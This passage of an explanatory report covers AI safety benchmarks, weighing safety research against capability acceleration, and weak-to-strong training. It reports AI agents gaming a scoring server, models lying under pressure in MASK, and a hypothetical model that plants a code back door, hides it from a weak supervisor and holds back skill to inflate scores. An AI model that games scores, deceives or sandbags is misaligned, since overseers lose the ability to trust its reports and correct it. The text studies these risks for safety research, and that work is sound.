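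Together, the newer studies support the main finding from 2024 that many tests described as measuring safety mostly measure capability. They give much less support to any fixed list of those tests.

### High correlations

A property can correlate highly with general capability and still be important. If larger models make fewer factual errors, they will presumably give bad medical advice less often, and fewer people will come to harm. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve, because companies will build larger models anyway.

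This is sensible advice if the improvement comes soon enough and goes far enough. But many people will use small, cheap models for years after the largest ones have improved. An average can also improve while rare, serious failures continue. Ren and colleagues say that if such failures persist as models grow, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. That would be a reason to write better tests, and it wouldn't show that larger models had solved the problem.

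A high correlation can even be a sign that earlier safety work succeeded. Suppose someone invents a training method that makes a model honest about whatever it knows, and every company adopts it. More capable models know more, so they now give more true answers, and truthfulness becomes closely correlated with capability. Someone who looked only at the correlation might wrongly conclude that truthfulness never needed safety research. Ren and colleagues want researchers to look for methods that make safety improve with scale in this way, so that they can move on to other problems.

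The correlation between safety and capability depends on which models researchers include and how developers trained them. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it was −0.66 among the base models in the 2024 study but only −0.18 among the chat models. A more capable base model is better at producing whatever a user asks for, and training models to refuse probably weakened that connection. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues recount that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more popular myths, but still larger models later did better.

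The selection of chat models in 2024 may also have made capability look especially important. Eight of the 26 were different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5. Models from one family tend to have similar training, so they differ mainly in size. Comparing them provides little evidence about what a new safety method could do.

### Low correlations

Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with general capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Randomly assigned scores would also have a correlation near zero.

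Real tests can have the same problem. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which records of AI agents' actions were unsafe. Wang and colleagues scored models on it in several ways, including by the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe. A program that calls every record safe would get full marks on that score, yet by the 2024 standard it looks like a promising safety measure, because its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 0.16. The benchmark's official score has the opposite weakness, since a program that calls every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

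An agent can also seem safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task they complete. An agent that refuses gets a good safety score, but so does one that tries to comply and can't use the software. The second agent becomes more dangerous as its skills improve.

Scoring methods can also lower a correlation. Desai and colleagues found that tests in which an AI judge grades free-form answers tend to rank models similarly, and that this shared format predicted the similarity between tests better than their shared subject did. Most of the capability tests from 2024 had fixed right answers, while many tests of harmful behaviour need a judge. Some of the apparent independence between safety and capability could therefore come from differences in how the tests are scored.

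Even a well-designed test may be a poor measure of the harm people care about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks researchers already knew about, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. These rates don't reflect how common each kind of request is. In one example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful requests. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in real conversations, so the paper estimated that the model would answer about six times as many of them. This estimate leaves out how much harm each answer does.

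### Comparing a model with itself

The main limit of the correlation test is that it compares different models, while judging a safety method requires knowing what it does to a single model. Among schoolchildren, reading ability rises with shoe size because older children read better and have bigger feet, but reading lessons improve reading without affecting shoe size. Similarly, truthfulness may rise with capability across models because larger models have more of both, but a particular method could still improve truthfulness alone.

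Suppose a team trains the invented model C to stop repeating myths that it can already identify as false. Its misconceptions score rises from 42 to 55, and its capabilities score stays at 0.2. It would be a mistake to dismiss this result as safetywashing, because general capability didn't change. A strict reader of the 2024 study might still do so, because the test had a correlation of 0.9 with capability across the five models.

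Another team trains C to think through each request before answering. C's jailbreak score rises from 55 to 75, but it also gets better at mathematics and programming, and its capabilities score rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The method has made the model considerably more capable, though a funder might mistake this for pure safety work because the jailbreak test had a correlation of only 0.1 with capability.

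*The MASK Benchmark* includes a real experiment of the first kind. Models trained with more computation tended to be less honest, but Ren, Agarwal and colleagues could make individual models more honest, for instance by directly adjusting their internal activity. The correlation was not evidence of whether this would work.

In their conference abstract, Ren and colleagues offer the capabilities score as a way to study safety methods as well as benchmarks. This works if researchers calculate the score for the same model before and after applying a method. But in the full paper, they are sceptical of relying on people to hold the model constant. Early research on how well image classifiers handled blurred or damaged pictures used measures that adjusted for general capability, but later work moved away from them. Once a score becomes popular, companies also have a strong incentive to raise it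 by any means. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that separate out capability by design, as the better calibration measure does.

A safety benchmark that separates out capability makes sense for public rankings, where each company enters a different model and nobody can hold anything constant. But it can't measure how much capability a method adds. To judge a method, researchers have to start with two copies of one model, apply the method to one, and give the other the same amount of ordinary training. They should then run both copies through several safety tests, including one for needless refusals, and through a broad set of capability tests.

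Researchers who check capability often do so to make sure that a method hasn't damaged the model. They need to report gains as carefully as losses. Suppose that ordinary training takes C's misconceptions score to 44 and its capabilities score to 0.3, while the copy trained with the new method reaches 55 and 0.9. A paper could truthfully state that the method improved safety with no loss of capability, without mentioning that most of the gap between C and the next best model, D, had closed.

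## Weighing a method's safety gain against the capability it adds

Testing a model with and without a new method gives a funder one result for safety and another for capability. These are on different scales, so the funder can't, for example, subtract 0.6 on a capabilities score from 11 points on a test of misconceptions. Most people who have tried to weigh the two use time as a common unit. They ask how many days of ordinary safety research the method is worth, and how many days sooner it brings more powerful AI.

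These attempts are based on differential technological development, the idea that people should speed up technologies that make the world safer and hold back dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, according to Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024).

### The break-even rule

For a method that does some of both, the rule is that it is worth developing if

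S > C × K

S is the safety gain, measured in days of the whole safety field's progress. K is the capability externality, the increase in general AI ability that safety research causes as a side effect, measured by how many days sooner more powerful AI arrives. C is the number of days of safety progress needed to make up for one day of that acceleration.

Suppose a team finds a better way to catch errors in AI-written code. It saves the safety field 21 days of work, but it also produces cleaner training data, which brings the next generation of models forward by 2 days. If C is 10, the acceleration cancels out 20 days of safety progress, leaving a net gain of one day. If C is 11, or the acceleration is 2.2 days, the result is a net loss of one day. Nobody can estimate these quantities to within 10%, so we can't tell whether this method is a net gain for safety.

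If the same method added only 0.2 days of acceleration, it would be worth developing at any C below 105. It often helps to work out this break-even value, S ÷ K, before arguing about C. A funder who thinks C is 3 and one who thinks it is 30 would both support this second version.

The rule uses a difference because a ratio of safety to capability can rank projects wrongly. A project that yields one day of safety progress and no acceleration has an infinite ratio. One that yields 40 days of safety progress and one day of acceleration has a lower ratio, but at a C of 10 it is worth 30 days, compared with one day for the first project.

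### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, has complained that people who worry about capability externalities rarely estimate how large they are. His own estimate for the safety field as a whole uses three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers. He puts it at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety, and considers this generous.
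- B is how much safety researchers accelerate capability if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would accelerate it by working on capability directly. He guesses 10%.
- C is the cost ratio, which he puts at 10.

The harm from the capability that safety work adds, as a share of the work's safety value, is A × B × C. If A is between 0.01 and 0.1, B is 0.1 and C is 10, that share is between 1% and 10%.

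A belongs in the formula because one researcher is a much bigger part of a small field than of a large one. If there are 100,000 AI researchers and 1,000 of them work on safety, a team of 100 safety researchers is a tenth of the safety field and contributes about 36.5 days of safety progress in a year. If the same people worked directly on capability, they would be a thousandth of the whole field and would bring powerful AI forward by about nine hours. As safety researchers with a B of 10%, they bring it forward by 53 minutes. At a C of 10, those 53 minutes cancel out about nine hours of safety progress, or 1% of what the team achieved.

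This arithmetic assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, which is too simple. Christiano thinks 10% more people working on capability would speed it up by only about 3%, because they would get in one another's way and computing power limits what they can do. But safety researchers get in one another's way too, so it isn't obvious how much this changes the result.

He says that many people in the safety community seem to believe B is about 1, and about 10 for good alignment work. Those beliefs lead to very different results:

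| B | Cost as a share of safety value, if A is 1% | If A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano agrees that capability externalities would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and would be a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 10. He finds this the most interesting disagreement in the debate.

B can be greater than 1 only if safety researchers advance capability more by accident than ordinary researchers do on purpose. Some people believe they do, because those who take advanced AI seriously tend to work out early what it will look like, and others then build it. People worried about safety also helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano replies that clever ideas have mattered much less to AI progress than the willingness to spend money on bigger models. He accepts that people who cared about safety sped up progress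 by training GPT-3, but he doesn't count this as a side effect of safety research because they were deliberately trying to advance capability. Much of the gap between a B of 0.1 and a B of 10 seems to come from whether one counts such decisions.

An average B is also a poor guide to any one method. The same safety team could produce a study of how models represent lies and a cheap new source of reliable training feedback, but capability teams have far more use for the feedback. For this reason, methods that reduce human supervision probably have a higher B than most safety research. RLHF is the example people argue about most.

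Christiano also thinks the formula overstates the downside, because it treats capability research as the only thing that brings powerful AI closer. Better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also contribute. He thinks capability research accounts for less than 30% of the total, so he puts the downside nearer 1%.

His other point is that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would probably lose much more than 30% of their output. Those who changed topic would crowd into the remaining ones, where others had already found the easiest results. He guesses that the loss would be at least two to four times as large as if all safety research shrank by 30%.

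Crowding can't explain all of this. If ten topics are equally good and unrelated, dropping three loses 30% of the output if their researchers stop working, and less if they do anything useful elsewhere. The loss can exceed 30% only if the abandoned topics are better than average or other topics depend on them. Both are plausible. Faults that today's models already have, such as stating falsehoods confidently, are easier to study than faults that nobody has seen yet, and customers also want developers to fix them. Giving up 30% of safety work to avoid side effects isn't worthwhile if they reduce the work's value by only 1% to 10%, but it could be if B is 10.

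### What a month of acceleration costs

C can be well above 1 because other useful preparation happens alongside safety research. Governments draft laws, companies improve their security, and the public learns what AI can do. If powerful AI arrives a month sooner, people lose a month of all this preparation, including the safety research. A C of 10 roughly means that safety research is a tenth of all useful preparation. Christiano thought C had been much lower in the past, when there was little other preparation, and he expected it to rise as the world responded to AI. If he was right, it may already be above 10.

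An economics-style model gives much lower values. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from using existing models. It depends on how capable they are and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody can be sure of beforehand. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both.

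*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that slower progress has two opposing effects on risk. Safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability, but everyone also spends longer exposed to each level's state hazard, the risk that accumulates with time spent at that level. Delay reduces total risk only if what researchers learn in the extra time lowers risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

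*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a figure of 8.3% for the reduction in every later hazard from a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power. At that rate, halving those hazards takes about eight months. If future models carry a total risk of disaster of 5%, a month of research reduces it by about 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the models already in use carry a risk of 0.1 points a month. Accelerating by a month then gives up the 0.4-point reduction but avoids 0.1 points of exposure. This raises total risk by 0.3 points, so C is about 0.75. If the models in use instead carry a risk of 0.5 points a month, acceleration makes people slightly safer, and C is negative.

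C is so low here because the model contains only computing power, capability and safety knowledge. It leaves out laws and security improvements that people could lose by hurrying, so a reader who thinks those matter would need a higher C. The 8.3% comes from choosing the productivity of safety research to fit a judgment about overall risk, not from observation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the true productivity as unknown.

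### Work that takes a fixed number of years

The break-even rule assumes that people can make up for lost time by doing more safety work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, thinks this is often impossible. In *A note about differential technological development*, he objects to researchers who justify their work by saying it advances alignment more than capability.

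His example concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Suppose that aligning it takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these among themselves, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that researchers can work on at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people help.

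If AGI is 26 years away, problems that need 25 years can be finished with one year to spare. A project that completes all 900 of the shareable person-years but brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years for those problems. Soares calls this "a death sentence". The break-even rule could still favor the project. It does what 180 people would do in 60 months and brings AGI forward by 24 months, so it passes at any C below 2.5.

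No fixed value of C works in this example, because the harm from losing two years depends on how far away AGI is. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, since 38 is still more than 25. If it were 20 years away, there would already be too little time to solve the four problems, with or without the loss. The two years change the outcome only when AGI is between 25 and 27 years away. The model therefore shows that a large amount of safety work can fail to compensate for a small loss of time, though not that every acceleration is terrible.

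Soares expects the slow problems to be the ones that need new concepts, such as a theory of how minds pursue goals. Observing how models behave is easier to divide among teams working in parallel. By this standard, adding people can speed up most research on reducing human supervision. One reader of his post asked about this kind of research, since many methods of scalable oversight improve capability if they work, and so advance some alignment plans while using up the time that others need.

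Christiano disagrees with Soares that alignment research has to happen in sequence while capability research can be divided among many people, and he thinks Soares offers no real evidence or argument for this. Soares does offer historical comparisons, but they come from mathematics and theoretical physics. He doubts, for instance, that anyone could have reached a theory like general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. Another reader pointed out that engineering is usually much easier to divide up, which is why technology has advanced so quickly in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve.

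Some parts of capability research may also take a fixed time. If so, speeding up only the other parts would bring AGI no closer, and the capability externality would be smaller than it looks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how such limits would matter once AI systems do AI research themselves. Mild limits would slow the resulting acceleration, and severe ones would prevent it, even with a huge number of artificial researchers. But each artificial researcher might improve its judgement much faster than a human can, so a problem that takes people 25 years of thought might take AI systems less time.

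The 25-year figure is invented, and nobody has shown which alignment problems, if any, are like this. Still, a funder who suspects some are should ask whether a method saves labour on a problem that more people could solve anyway. If it does, even a small acceleration in capabilities may outweigh the benefit.

### What others would have done anyway

Safety gains and capability externalities both depend on what would have happened without the project. Suppose a team finds a training method two years before anyone else would have, and during those two years the method produces 24 days of safety progress and 2 days of acceleration. If C is 10, the acceleration offsets 20 days of safety progress, so the team's net contribution is 4 days.

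Suppose somebody else would have found the method after six months. If the effects build up evenly, the team is responsible for only a quarter of them, which is 6 days of safety progress and half a day of acceleration. Its net contribution falls to 1 day. A method that produced 16 days of safety progress and 2 of acceleration would still do net harm, but the team's share of that harm would fall from 4 days to 1. Researchers who excuse the acceleration because others would soon have caused it can't also claim the whole safety gain.

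A method's safety and capability effects can shrink by different amounts when we subtract what would have happened anyway. A product team might have found the method within six months and used it to build a better coding assistant, but never to look for hidden faults. The safety researchers would then be responsible for only half a day of capability acceleration but for most of the safety gain. If instead another safety team was about to make the same discovery and keep it private, the team that publishes first adds little to safety but may be fully responsible for what capability researchers do with the paper.

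*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, warns against assuming that others would soon have made a discovery anyway. Few researchers work at the cutting edge, and they miss things. For example, a small circle of hobbyists knew about asking models to reason step by step several years before it became common practice, and labs then trained models to do it. Conjecture adds that if every alignment researcher used the same excuse, the small accelerations would add up. If fifty teams each brought powerful AI forward by two days, it would arrive more than three months sooner.

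*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that early progress compounds, so a small step now can bring dangerous AI much closer. A reader replied that this is wrong for the exponential growth the essay describes. If capability doubles every T months, a method that raises it by a fraction x brings every later level forward by T × log₂(1 + x) months. With a doubling time of 12 months, a 5% improvement brings dangerous AI forward by about 26 days, whether it is two years away or ten.

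Compounding does matter if growth speeds up as capability rises, which could happen when AI systems do more of the research. If the growth rate is proportional to capability, a 5% improvement removes about 4.8% of the time left before capability becomes enormous. That is almost six months when ten years are left, but only about 17 days when one year is left. Conjecture's warning about early steps could therefore be right, though not for the reason in its essay.

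### The safety range and the capability frontier

Counting days is awkward when the main worry is that a developer will build an AI it can't handle. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) addresses this worry directly by comparing a developer's capability frontier with its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

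Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, a lab's capability frontier is at 60 and its safety range reaches 66, giving it a margin of 6. An oversight method that extends the range by 5 and the frontier by 2 widens the margin to 9. A method that extends the range by 2 and the frontier by 5 narrows it to 3, which is still safe. The same method would be dangerous for a lab that started with a margin of only 2, because its frontier would end up one point outside its safety range.

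A method that makes more powerful AI possible moves the frontier only when the developer uses it to build that AI. Carlsmith calls the ability to hold back "capability restraint" and treats it as a separate source of safety. The lab with a margin of 2 could adopt the better oversight and stop at 62 until it had extended its range further. It would also need to know roughly where its range ended, which Carlsmith calls "risk evaluation". A developer that overestimates its range may deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

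The problem is worse with several developers, because their frontiers and ranges differ. If the first lab publishes its method, a rival with a frontier of 58 and a range of 59 might use it only to train stronger models, which would move its frontier to 60 and leave its range at 59. A funder who looked only at the first lab would count the method as a success.

The frontier and the range also affect each other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes, and then argues against, a defense of rapid development based on the claim that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier. On this view, results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, so researchers need strong models to study, and strong models can also do some of the research. If this is right, part of any acceleration produces safety progress, which lowers C.

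A reader of Soares's post called the hopeful version of this "alignment escape velocity". Today's methods would be good enough to align today's systems, and those systems would help develop methods for aligning the next ones before anyone built them. But developers would have to wait for those methods before building the next systems. A more capable assistant for alignment research is little help if a lab is already using it to train a successor that the lab can't align.

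### What people have measured and what they have guessed

A is the only one of Christiano's three numbers that anyone has come close to measuring. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. With B at 10% and C at 10, this raises the harm from side effects from 0.3% to 8.3% of the value of safety work. The safety field's growth is good news, but each new project now adds a smaller share to the field's progress, so its side effects are larger relative to its benefit.

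The paper count has limits because the classifier used only titles and abstracts, and the line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as reliability is blurred. Much safety research also appears only as blog posts, reports or preprints, and companies leave much of their capability research unpublished.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on subjects such as policy. Six hundred people would be 1% of a field of 60,000. The estimate is based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, with a final guess for each organisation. Readers thought the numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were too low, and one argued from past revisions that the total might be missing a third to a half of the people. Even so, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026)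 suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Computing power may matter more than staff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a lab that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, a ratio of ten to one. That would put A near the top of Christiano's range, but the split is an assumption taken from a forecast and is little evidence of what any real lab does.

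Researchers can measure how much a method raises a model's scores, but nobody has measured how many days that accelerates AI progress, so they have to guess. Christiano makes a similar guess about money in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimates that raising total investment in AI by 2% to 5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, depending on how fast investment was already growing and how quickly returns diminish. He knows the field and his guess is reasonable, but no experiment supports it.

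The safety gain has the same weakness. A team can show that its method halves the number of errors reviewers miss, but to convert this into 21 days of safety progress, someone has to judge how much those errors mattered and how long other researchers would have needed to get the same result. C, the date at which others would have found a method, the number of years alignment problems need and the edge of a lab's safety range are also guesses.

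Because these inputs are so uncertain, the break-even rule works best with ranges. Suppose a funder thinks a method adds between 5 and 40 days of safety progress, that it causes between 0.5 and 2 days of acceleration, and that C is between 1 and 30. The net effect could be anywhere from −55 to +39.5 days, so the rule can't determine whether the method is worth developing. If tests show that the method adds almost nothing to general capability, and the funder can put the acceleration below 0.1 days, the loss from acceleration is at most 3 days. The method is then worth developing even on the funder's most pessimistic assumptions.

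## Weak-to-strong training and the difference between eliciting skill and securing alignment

Weak-to-strong training probably makes models at least somewhat more capable, because its purpose is to get better answers out of a strong model. Its supporters think people could also use it to align models they can no longer check. Whether they are right depends on what kind of knowledge the training brings out and whether the model acts on it.

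### The set-up and the score

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a weak model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new questions. They train a strong model on these labels, mistakes included. They also train another copy of the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

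PGR = (trained student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the copy trained on true answers reaches 80%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the copy, so PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

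PGR doesn't show the size of the gap. If the supervisor scores 79%, the student scores 79.75% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is again 0.75, although the student scores less than one point higher than the supervisor. Calculating PGR also requires knowing the correct answers, so nobody can calculate it for the tasks that motivate the research.

### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up with base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest. The researchers used 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, and ChatGPT preference data, where it had to predict which of two answers people had preferred.

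The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On the language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, PGR could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was near 0 with the smallest supervisors. On the preference data, the task closest to how companies align chatbots, it was usually only about 0.1. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work badly on superhuman models without further research.

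Their most successful change was to let the student disagree with its supervisor. Normally, if the supervisor puts the probability that a statement is true at 80%, training pulls the student towards 80%. The new method takes a weighted average of that figure and the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The student's prediction had a weight of up to 0.75 for the largest students. At that weight, if the prediction rounds to 0 ("false"), the target becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pulls the student towards 20% instead of 80%. On the language questions, with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. No method they tried, including this one, worked everywhere.

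Eliciting the knowledge may have been easy in these experiments. On many of the language tasks, showing the largest models five correctly answered examples worked about as well as training them on true answers. Burns and colleagues also warn that pre-training had probably exposed the models to similar questions, whereas superhuman knowledge might never appear in anything people have written. Earlier exposure to the answers can't explain every success, though, because in one check on images, a student that had seen no labels in pre-training outperformed the older image classifier it learned from. The classifier's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42.

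### Nine AI agents work on the problem

In the spring of 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

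Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five more days. Each devised methods, wrote code and ran experiments in its own workspace. The agents shared results on a forum and sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR without revealing the true labels. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison partly reflects a difference in effort. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also request a score as often as they liked, which allowed them to fit their methods to the test. Some agents gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

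Results on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human-tuned methods' score on code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That second method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

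The researchers also tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The company's announcement describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but the technical post calls it one of the top performers and gives it a PGR of 0.78.

### How one of the discovered methods works

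The method the researchers tried in production estimates when the weak supervisor tends to be wrong, then weighs each of the supervisor's labels against the strong model's own prediction.

1. Before any training, the strong model compares each pair of answers several times, with different wordings and with the answers in both orders. With three wordings and two orders, this gives six opinions per pair.
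2. The method records how confident the supervisor was, which answer the strong model favoured on average, how much its six opinions varied, and whether the two models agreed.
3. From these features it estimates how often the supervisor makes mistakes on pairs of each kind. It has no true labels, so it looks for the error rates that would best explain the labels the supervisor actually gave.
4. It combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's opinion using Bayes' rule, which gives a new probability that answer A is better.
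5. The student trains on these new probabilities. Its predictions are now better than the untrained model's, so the method uses them to estimate the supervisor's errors again, recalculates the probabilities and repeats the process once more.

Suppose the strong model thinks there is a 70% chance that A is better, but the supervisor chooses B. On pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses B 40% of the time when A is better and 60% when B is better. Given the supervisor's choice, the probability that A is better is 0.7 × 0.4 ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the strong model still learns to prefer A. If the supervisor were more reliable and chose B 10% of the time when A is better and 90% when B is better, the probability would fall to about 21% and the strong model would learn to prefer B.

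When the supervisor is no better than chance, its label has no effect and the student learns from the strong model's own prediction. In production, those predictions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the predictions poorly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

### More usable skill

A student model that recovers most of the performance gap in chess has become better at chess, but few people would call it better aligned. Yet researchers calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) the same way for preference, mathematics and code. In each case, a high score means that the student gives more correct answers, which is a capability gain even if the model already contained the knowledge.

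The resulting models are also useful for building stronger ones. A model that can reliably tell a correct proof from a faulty one can grade millions of attempts while another model learns mathematics. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could teach AI agents to judge work with no clear right answer, such as research plans. A company could use the same methods to train a model to judge business plans. *Trust Functions* (2026) also describes keeping only the weak labels that are probably correct and using each trained student to teach the next. The gains compound from one student to the next, and the procedure is not limited to safety work.

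Some of the improvement may come from knowledge the student gains from the teacher, rather than from elicitation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It attributes the gain to differences in what the two models have learned. The student keeps much of its own knowledge and adds some of the teacher's.

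### Knowledge of what people want

One reply is that getting a model to use what it knows may be the hard part of alignment. Suppose a model writes a million lines of code for a hospital, and a manager asks whether any of it sends patient records elsewhere. No person could read it all in time. The model presumably knows what its code does, so making it a better programmer wouldn't help the manager, who needs an honest answer. Burns and colleagues hope to bring out such knowledge with weak labels on, for instance, whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true and whether code contains a hidden way in for attackers.

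Some evidence suggests that the approach extends to such subjects. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye and colleagues found that students outperformed their supervisors in all three areas. But the model must already have the relevant knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test with no supervisor, in which the hidden standard was a personal preference for poems that mention the sun, and the model did no better than chance.

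The reply is most convincing when the trained model's only job is to judge. If the model can recognise dangerous code and training gets it to say so reliably, people have a useful safety tool. The reply is less convincing for a model that acts on its own, because such a model can know what people want and still not do it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren and colleagues found that highly capable models usually gave the right answer to more than 70% of neutral factual questions. Under pressure to mislead, none of the leading models they compared was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. A plain question was enough to elicit the facts from these models, but they still lied under pressure.

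*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, found a similar split in GPT-5, which scored highest of all the models for factual accuracy and lowest for honesty. Across all the models, however, the two scores had a slight positive correlation.

Burns and colleagues would use a good judge as a reward model to train a well-behaved agent, a step their experiments left out. An agent that trains against a judge for long enough tends to find the cases the judge gets wrong, even if they are rare in an ordinary test. A judge with a PGR of 0.97 on a fixed set of questions could therefore still be a poor target for training, and Burns and colleagues list this as something to test.

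### A model with a reason to hide the truth

Suppose the model that wrote the hospital's code put in a back door, and the hospital trains that model to label code as safe or unsafe. The weak supervisor can't see the back door, so it labels the code safe. Ordinary weak-to-strong training rewards the model for matching the supervisor's labels, so it penalizes the true answer, "unsafe", and rewards the lie. The same happens wherever the supervisor has been fooled.

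Letting the student disagree doesn't fix this. The confidence method reinforces whatever the student outputs, so if it outputs "safe" despite having learned otherwise, training makes it more confident in that answer. The agents' method for correcting labels has the same weakness, because it gives the strong model's answers the most weight where the supervisor is unreliable. This works well if the model answers honestly, but a dishonest model would have the most influence where nobody could check it.

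Burns and colleagues want to avoid deception by eliciting knowledge from base models, which they explicitly assume will be intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive. This is reasonable for a model that has only learned to predict text, but harder to apply to one that has already had long training as an agent. Their experiments don't test this assumption.

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to the hospital case. They had weak models teach stronger ones to recognise harmless answers, then added a conflicting goal. In one version, the strong model earned extra reward for preferring harmful answers. In another, it also learned from data about helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm. They then looked at new mistakes, which were cases the strong model got right without the conflict and wrong with it.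 The deception score is the share of these mistakes that involved something the strong model knew and the weak one didn't, so 30 out of 100 would give a score of 0.3.

Such mistakes appeared in almost all of the experiments, and their share grew as the gap between the models widened. Using a medium-sized model as an intermediary reduced the problem somewhat. But "deception" may be too strong a word, since the mistakes can arise without any intention to deceive. Where the weak model is unsure, its labels are close to 50% and influence the student only slightly, so any competing reward will change the student's answers most easily there. The mistakes are still a problem for supervision because they collect where the supervisor can't detect them.

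A model that held back its knowledge could even raise the PGR. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the strong model is capable of 90%, so the true PGR is 0.5. If the model also holds back when researchers train it on true answers and scores only 80%, they would use 80% as the ceiling and calculate a PGR of 0.75.

### Errors that the student copies

Even a model that isn't deceptive can learn its supervisor's mistakes. How many it learns depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. When Burns and colleagues corrupted labels at random, students could ignore most of the errors because they had no pattern to learn. When the student could easily predict the supervisor's errors, it improved very little on the supervisor. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, such as "I think this is correct", so the student only had to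 repeat it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the mathematics for a simple case, in which the student is a linear model that keeps the part of its training signal it can represent and discards the rest. Its average squared error is then

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

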